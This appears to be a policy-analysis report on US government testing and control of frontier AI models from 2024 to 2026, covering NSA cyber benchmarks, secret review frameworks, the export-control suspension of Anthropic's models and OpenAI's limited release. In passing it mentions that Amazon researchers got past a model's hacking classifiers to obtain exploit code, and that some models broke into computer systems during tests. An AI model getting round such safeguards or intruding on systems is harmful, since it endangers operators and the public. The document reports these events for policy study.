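CAISI shared the testing of frontier models with the government's security agencies. In October 2024 President Biden had divided the work among AISI, the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Trump left Biden's instructions in force until June 2026. He then gave the NSA, rather than the Commerce Department, the lead in deciding which models were good enough at hacking to need special attention.

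### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

Executive Order 14110 had left military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate document, National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024 (White House, 2024). The memorandum has a public main text and a classified annex on subjects such as countering adversaries' use of AI. It directed officials, as an executive order does, but placed no duties on companies.

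Biden made AISI "the primary United States Government point of contact with private sector AI developers". *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024), a note by the law firm Fenwick, called this promotion a "coronation". A White House fact sheet explained that companies needed one office to deal with, staffed by people who understood the technology. AISI was to set up voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before deployment, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

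Two other agencies took on the risks that a civilian standards office was least able to judge. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the NSA had 120 days to develop a way of testing whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department had the same time to prepare classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would lead those tests for the whole government, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*. The department would also help coordinate work on chemical and biological threats.

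This division exists largely because some of the testing requires classified knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details are both correct and secret. Neither AISI nor an AI company could keep a full set of those details in its own office.

Biden also tried to gather test results in one place. Any agency that ran or paid for safety tests of AI systems had to share the results with AISI within 30 days of finishing, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. AISI had 180 days to publish guidance for developers on testing and managing risks.

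On 20 November 2024 the Commerce Department gave the arrangement a standing group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. AISI chaired it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first outside members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's chief AI office
- ten national laboratories and their parent, the Energy Department
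- the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks
- the National Institutes of Health

Members would jointly develop tests and carry out red-teaming, covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

### What remained in force in 2025

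Biden issued the memorandum to carry out a section of Executive Order 14110, but it stayed in effect for more than sixteen months after Trump revoked the order. In January 2025, Trump asked his national security adviser which of Biden's memoranda to rescind. He did not rescind this one until June 2026, when he replaced it with a new memorandum, as the privacy advocacy group EPIC notes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*.

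The memorandum's formal survival is weak evidence that officials followed its instructions. The NSA's and the Energy Department's testing deadlines fell on 21 February 2025, a month into Trump's second term, and AISI's deadline for advising developers fell on 22 April. The White House could have let the deadlines pass without telling anyone.

The history of TRAINS is stronger evidence of continuity. The original announcement named six bodies, counting the NSA separately from the Defense Department. In a May 2026 update to its page on the taskforce, NIST reported that the group had kept growing under CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies.

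The Action Plan adopted much the same design, with CAISI testing frontier models alongside expert agencies, but it had no equivalent of the 30-day rule on sharing results. Lutnick had already made CAISI the main contact for industry in June 2025.

The Commerce Department was still in charge of testing in the spring of 2026. On 6 May, Insurance Journal (2026) described CAISI as the government's main hub for testing AI models. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would oversee the tests under that week's new agreements with developers, and *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* explained that TRAINS would carry them out. The NSA was already part of the testing as a member of TRAINS, which Commerce led.

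### Claude Mythos and the order Trump declined to sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some of these flaws were unknown to the software's makers, so they had no fix ready. A criminal with such a model could attack hospitals or banks before anyone could protect them, but defenders could also use it to find the flaws first.

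The announcement alarmed officials in Washington. It helped push the White House to "reverse course and back some safety measures", according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

Mythos was less of a break than the reaction suggests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading AI developers, accepts in *The AI Security Landscape* that models can now find new vulnerabilities by themselves, but denies that this came from a sudden jump in ability. It cites a forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. The forecast proved largely correct. Skill at repairing software is only indirect evidence of skill at attacking it, and developers have an interest in calming regulators. But the Action Plan had also warned of new cyber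 risks "in the near future". Anthropic's decision to hold back a product made it much harder for the White House to leave those risks to voluntary testing by a small office.

By early May the administration was considering an order that would have required developers to get approval before deploying a model. A later draft reportedly provided for a 90-day review. Trump declined to sign it on 21 May and postponed the ceremony. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reports that he worried such a policy could weaken America's technological lead.

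Trump signed a weaker version of the order in private on 2 June. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back AI Executive Order Setting 30-Day Voluntary Safety Review*, an article on the technology site Techstrong.ai, describes it as a compromise after weeks of argument inside the administration.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Most of the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) concerns defence against hackers. In it, Trump gave agencies 30 days to better protect military and civilian government networks, and told CISA to help smaller operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury would set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

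The testing provisions are in section 3. Trump assigned them jointly to the Treasury, the Defense Department through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through CISA. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies build a classified set of benchmarks to measure what AI models can do in cyber operations, and fix a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
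2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is still developing meets that definition.
3. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government has to respect agreed protections for secrecy, security and intellectual property.
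5. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, which may itself come well before a public release. Techstrong.ai and the introduction to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) instead describe them as a period before public deployment. Anthropic had followed a similar sequence to the order's with Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations first.

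The third step moved authority away from the Commerce Department. NIST's director takes part in consultations on the system's design but is not among the officials the NSA's director must consult about the determination. A month earlier, CAISI had been the main tester. Breaking Defense reported the change in *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

The order lets CAISI continue its work, however. It preserves powers that departments already hold and does not cancel CAISI's agreements with developers, so CAISI could still test for biological and chemical dangers, which the new benchmarks do not cover. CAISI also kept testing models for hacking ability, as its joint report with the British institute on Kimi K3 showed that July. The NSA took over only the authority to decide which American models deserved special treatment because of their cyber abilities.

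Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation". This widely repeated description is inaccurate because CAISI had already been evaluating unreleased models for the same administration. The law firm's description of the order as voluntary in form but substantial in the institutions it creates is better supported.

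### The clause against licensing

Under Section 3(c), the testing provisions cannot be read to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can ignore the framework, and a poor result on the classified benchmarks does not by itself block a release.

Trump gave up less power through the clause than it appears. As Just Security argued, he could not lawfully have created a licensing system in this order without citing a statute that allowed one or getting a new law from Congress, and the order cites no such statute. Biden had at least invoked the Defense Production Act for his reporting requirement, though critics doubted that even this gave him enough authority.

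*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considers the clause the most important in the order because it ruled out "an FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The center still prefers the order to Biden's as a basis for reviewing models, because a future compulsory system would need a benchmark for judging when a model has become dangerous.

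That point about method is fair because a good cyber benchmark would catch the small but dangerous models that Biden's computing threshold could miss, provided their developers submitted them. Outsiders cannot examine the NSA's benchmark, however, so they cannot judge whether it is good.

### Memorandum 11

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024. The new memorandum mostly concerns how the military and intelligence agencies obtain and use AI. Trump told them to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that he also told them to help guard those models and the data centres that run them against foreign adversaries.

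The Departments of Defense and Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center would work with companies on this security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the work could include joint testing and research. The memorandum also calls for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", so concern about control remained part of policy on the government's own systems.

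Small Wars Journal's *Speed over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. EPIC objects that the memorandum mentions constitutional rights and privacy but gives agencies little idea of how to protect them. Others were more favourable. Rocco, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the memorandum's instructions to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons and to buy models from several suppliers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, saw the memorandum as an attempt to manage dependence on technology that the government "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

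The main effect on testing was to end Biden's instructions. AISI's designation as industry's first contact lapsed with the 2024 memorandum, as did the rule that agencies send AISI their results within 30 days. CAISI kept the contact role under Lutnick's June 2025 statement, which a later Commerce Secretary can withdraw. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to fifteen officials, from the Secretary of State to the director of the personnel office, but not to the Secretary of Commerce.

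### The NSA as tester and customer

The NSA was well qualified for its new role. Its staff attack and defend computer networks, and Biden had already chosen it to develop cyber tests. It can also compare a model's abilities with classified intelligence on what foreign hackers can do.

But the NSA also wants to use the models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The article notes that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any had shared an unreleased model.

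The New York Times had reported earlier that month that the NSA was trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A model that is dangerous in a criminal's hands may thus be valuable to the agency that assesses it. This gives the NSA a reason to want early access, and possibly to prefer that others not have the model. CAISI is part of a civilian department that promotes American industry, so its bias is towards getting products to market.

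### Comparison with Executive Order 14110

The Congressional Research Service found in July 2026 that "certain tasks" in Trump's order were similar to those in Executive Order 14110, but it did not list them. The closest match is the work on benchmarks, because Biden had told NIST to develop ways to measure harmful capabilities, including in cybersecurity. Both presidents also wanted developers to tell the government about powerful models early, but only Biden tried to require it.

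The table includes the memoranda that accompanied each order, since Biden assigned much of his testing in the second document.

| | Biden, 2023–2024 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | AISI leads; the NSA handles cyber risks and the Energy Department nuclear ones | The NSA's director makes the key determination; Treasury and CISA help design the process; Commerce is consulted |
| Which risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyber capabilities |
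| How the government selects models | Computing power used in training, as an interim measure for reporting | Performance on classified cyber benchmarks |
| Legal force | Compulsory reports; voluntary tests | Voluntary throughout, with licensing ruled out |
| Openness | Public draft guidance and some published results; confidential company reports and a classified annex | Classified benchmarks; results shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

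Biden's and Trump's testing policies differ less in legal force than the political arguments over Trump's order suggest. Trump did not bring back Biden's compulsory reports, but testing was voluntary under both presidents. The Congressional Research Service sees Trump's order as continuing a federal approach that relies mostly on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with companies and powers that agencies already had.

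The choice of risks changed more. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as making systems act in line with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. A model that could help design a pathogen but was only mediocre at hacking would fall below the order's threshold. CAISI or the Energy Department might still find the danger, but only through separate arrangements.

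Testing also became less open, although much of it had been secret under Biden. The Congressional Research Service notes that AISI's early agreements with developers did not provide for public reporting on tests and did not include every frontier company. Still, in July 2024 NIST published a draft guide on managing the misuse of dual-use models, which outsiders could read and criticise. Trump's order made secrecy the rule for the benchmarks themselves. A week later, according to press reports, officials told CAISI to pause its published evaluations.

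The order also has practical problems. It relies on existing agency funds, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had made no specific request for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Developers can decline to take part, and even if they participate, 30 days may be too short to find a danger. Storing sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would also give foreign spies an attractive target.

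### The framework of August 2026

The White House met its deadline for the framework but did not publish it. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reported in August that the framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

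On 4 August, officials went through the document with companies in Washington. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with some smaller firms. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that companies without an invitation did not learn what the document contained.

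Most public knowledge of the framework comes from people Axios interviewed after the briefings. By their account, a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national-security risk. During the 30-day review, models would be kept in high-security systems that limit employees' access and log in detail who used them. Several officials, rather than one agency, would take part in the review.

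The framework leaves out open-weight models, which Trump's order could have covered because it selected models by cyber ability alone. The framework also refers to national-security risks in general, which might let officials look beyond hacking, but it doesn't define those risks, so a developer cannot tell.

Leaving out open-weight models is hard to justify on technical grounds. Testing before release is more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The exclusion matters less than it might because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to hand unreleased models to the NSA. It would matter much more if an American company released the weights of a frontier model.

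Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, Axios reported. Testers would then examine nearly the same product that customers use. But they would learn about a dangerous model late, after its developer had spent the money to build it and announced a release date. Biden's reporting rule, by contrast, had covered training runs that companies were still planning.

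In August, Defense One could not establish that the programme was fully operating or that any company had submitted a model through it. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). CBS News confirmed on 10 September that the White House had not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The White House appears not to have released it by early December.

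Conner's second question is directly relevant to earlier policy, because AISI tested American models jointly with the British institute in 2024. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner.

### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to classify the benchmarks. If developers could see the tasks, they could train on them, and the scores would stop measuring general ability. They could also train a model to score just below a published threshold. The tasks might draw on flaws in real software or on the NSA's knowledge of foreign hacking, and publishing that information would help attackers.

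Experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the classified benchmarks as part of a more systematic way of managing risks from frontier models. They also valued the closer coordination with industry. Secrecy may make that coordination easier because companies do not want rivals to learn about unreleased products.

None of this explains why the whole framework has to be secret. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the government to withhold the framework. The framework covers matters such as who may take part, how the government protects a company's model and how it selects trusted partners, and officials could publish these rules without revealing any test questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

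Semafor offered a less suspicious explanation. It agreed that the public would not trust secret methods for approving medicines or testing cars, but thought the government had little to hide yet because the science of testing frontier models was still new. The vague definitions that Axios described fit this explanation. They are also a reason to publish, since outside researchers could help improve them.

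Secrecy also harms competition. Stan argues that it favours the large companies that have read the rules. Open-source developers, who were largely absent from the preview, have no obligations under the framework, but they also had little chance to influence it. A smaller company with a closed model is worse off, because it cannot tell whether its next product might qualify.

### Who checks the NSA

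The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) makes the most detailed criticism of the order's design. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside body with technical expertise checks either decision, so an error could go unnoticed.

The order's wording supports most of this. Three departments design the benchmarks together, but the director makes the determination. Section 3 doesn't make clear whether that means setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The federation and Defense One both take it to include decisions about particular models. The director has to consult other officials, but they all belong to the same administration.

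The federation proposes two changes that would keep the benchmarks classified. First, the Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and because their outside work is limited, they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Second, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, so that a hospital network or power company could see whether it qualified.

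Such research centres would be well placed to catch technical mistakes. But they would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. The second proposal is easier to carry out and would return some authority to the Commerce Department. Publishing eligibility rules would reveal nothing about the tests and would make it harder for officials to reward favoured companies with early access.

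### How voluntary the system is

Some critics think the word "voluntary" is misleading. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", though the think tank had praised the Action Plan a year earlier. The essay's main evidence is that the administration restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within weeks of the order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from the left.

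That evidence concerns the government's actions outside the framework. The order itself gives officials no power to punish a developer that declines to participate, but a company may reasonably consider its other dealings with the government. Defense One reported that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, and that a judge had temporarily blocked parts of that action. A developer that hopes to sell to the Defense Department might hesitate to refuse an invitation from one of its agencies.

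Companies also had their own reasons to cooperate. DLA Piper (2026) saw the number of existing agreements between AI companies and the Defense Department, the NSA and Commerce as a sign that the companies were willing. OpenAI and Anthropic had shared models with AISI since 2024, when the government had much less interest in restricting releases.

On 29 September Trump added another voluntary arrangement, a two-page accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An outside auditor or evaluator would then assess the controls, and an independent board committee would oversee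 the whole system.

The accord covers biological and chemical threats, which the order's benchmarks leave out, and models that break into computer systems without their developers intending it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed incidents of that kind during tests. But under the accord, the companies arrange the checks, not the government. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord created no new legal requirements, though the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

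## Government limits on two model releases in June 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models. By the end of the month, his administration had limited access to new models from two American companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved customers, because the White House had asked it to start small.

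### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers that automatically block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it for defensive security work.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon, a major investor in the company, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

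Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without details. Anthropic did not do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

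Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide that evening. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials had wanted this result and used export controls to achieve it. Their demand earlier that day supports that reading, because it did not distinguish between Americans and foreigners.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude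 Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing on X that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the administration had just disclaimed any power to license models.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that a particular kind of transaction needs an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which had drafted Biden's reporting rule, can impose such a requirement immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department had used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.

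The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepted that the risk had a factual basis but found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner.

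A more basic legal problem is whether someone who reads a model's answer to a prompt has received an export at all. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code. The bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

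The first of Commerce's two possible replies concerns distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers. If distillation can transfer a model's abilities, access to the model may amount to a release. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that the rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

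Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, gives the second reply in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Export law defines "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might cover a model's answers about cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face. But this theory better supports blocking particular answers than restricting a whole model, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves. The government's case was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who had access to the weights and weakest for ordinary users, who were most of the people the order affected.

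### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to begin with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the government's first request to an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also discussed the release with Lutnick on 24 June and told staff the same day that it would be limited.

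The preview began two days later. OpenAI sent the government customers' names and received feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Neither the company nor the White House claimed that any law required this. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described the limit as a "short-term step" towards general release and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

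CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A White House official objected to the source's description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

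The official was right about the law, but in practice OpenAI delayed a major product under an arrangement it openly disliked. The company had an obvious reason to cooperate after seeing what happened to Anthropic, although its talks with officials had started before then.

### Further than Biden's order

Executive Order 14110 gave the government no comparable control over releases. A developer that reported an alarming test result to the Commerce Department could still release the model the next day.

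| | Reporting duty under Executive Order 14110 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government action | Required reports on training, security and tests | Required a licence for use by foreigners | Asked for a limited first release |
| Legal basis claimed | Defense Production Act | Export-control law | None |
| Models covered | Any above a published computing threshold | Two named models | One named family of models |
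| Effect on release | None | Fable offline for almost three weeks; Mythos partly restored after two | General release delayed by 13 days |

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had favoured light regulation. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, the Action Plan's main drafter, said the country now had an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2026) described a move from the plan's "staunchly pro-innovation stance" to "an ad hoc licensing regime". White House officials were choosing a private company's first customers less than a year after the White House had accused Biden, in the plan, of preparing onerous regulation.

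Biden's worldwide framework for chip exports, published in January 2025, weakens the contrast slightly because it also controlled the export of some model weights. But that was a general rule about transferring a model itself, while Lutnick restricted the use of models that stayed on Anthropic's servers. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework because it "would have stifled American innovation".

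The restriction also conflicted with the plan's aim of selling American AI abroad. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign customers might decide not to rely on American AI in the long term.

### The emergency argument

The administration's defenders say it faced an urgent danger and an uncooperative company. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the bypass could make a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported a concern that an organisation it could not identify had already gained access to Mythos.

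On this view, another president would have done much the same. Export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability these controls exist to govern. The Bureau of Industry and Security also took drastic action under Biden, when it imposed controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) compares the Fable order with those controls.

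It is doubtful that the danger was an emergency. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration that had caused alarm. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also found no risk beyond those other public models already posed. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to AP (2026).

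Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he attributed the decision to the government's own risk evaluation and said CAISI was responsible for such assessments. CAISI has not published an evaluation of Fable 5, so outsiders cannot compare its evidence with Anthropic's.

Some critics suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens retaliation as an explanation. The government threatened Anthropic with prosecution, while OpenAI received a request, but the threat came after Anthropic had turned down a request.

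An administration of either party might well have asked both companies to wait. Many of the critics accepted that some models are too dangerous to release, and Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. The emergency argument is fairly good for GPT-5.6, since officials had until August to finish their testing framework and needed a temporary arrangement. It is less convincing for Fable 5, because urgency can explain a sudden call for a pause but not why officials gave the company so little evidence or applied a rule about foreign military intelligence to its own engineers.

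### What informal pressure means for durability

Neither intervention required a new institution. Two White House offices could make a request to OpenAI without a statute or a budget. Kessler said that Commerce could send its letter to Anthropic without the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licences. Commerce had only a consulting role in Executive Order 14409's classified tests, but the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the department used its export powers before those tests existed.

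Officials relied on CAISI when they wanted to end the limits. It examined Anthropic's revised safeguards and GPT-5.6 before each model's general release. A government without capable testers could still stop a model, but it would have less basis for deciding when to allow it again.

The interventions did not establish a settled rule. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm was not neutral, since it represented Legion LegalTech, an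 Anthropic customer that had challenged the restriction in court, but these omissions matter to every developer.

Legion, which has employees in Canada, argued in a lawsuit that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. The case might have produced a legal rule on whether using a model is an export, but Legion dropped it after access returned.

A later president would therefore inherit the same statutes and an example of how to use them, but no procedure. That president could restrict another model by letter, or never do so, without having to revoke anything. Companies have to plan for both possibilities. Kessler told the committee that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the voluntary route in Trump's order. Fortune (2026) described the risk of another shutdown as a threat to Anthropic's plans to go public.

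Anthropic responded by promising the government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for tests. Those promises strengthen federal testing for now, but they depend on Anthropic's relationship with the current administration.

Mayer Brown suggested a more stable approach, in which the bureau would publish technical criteria for the models that concern it and add them to a temporary category in its export-control list. Developers could then check a model against the criteria before release, and a later administration would have a written rule to keep, amend or repeal. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". The unpublished August framework may contain some of those rules.

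## The NIST risk framework and the rules for agencies' own use of AI

Most federal AI is far less powerful than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) notes that agencies reported more than 2,000 uses in 2024, from spotting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. Such systems are covered by a voluntary framework from NIST and binding rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Trump administration told NIST to remove three subjects from the framework, and it rewrote OMB's rules within three months of taking office.

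### The framework's four functions

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months before Executive Order 14110. Congress had called for it in a 2020 law. More than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

The framework treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work of managing risk into four functions:

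- **Govern.** An organisation sets its policies, trains its staff, keeps a list of its AI systems and decides who answers for each one. This function supports the other three.
- **Map.** It works out what a system is for, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. It should then know enough to decide whether to build or buy the system at all.
- **Measure.** It tests the system for the risks it has identified and keeps tracking them.
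- **Manage.** It decides which risks to deal with first and acts on them, if necessary by taking the system out of use.

NIST does not tell organisations how much risk is acceptable. As Friedler and Selbst point out, a company that tolerates a lot of risk could follow the framework and do very little. This flexibility made the framework easy for different industries to adopt, but it means following the framework proves little about how safe a system is.

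### Removing three subjects

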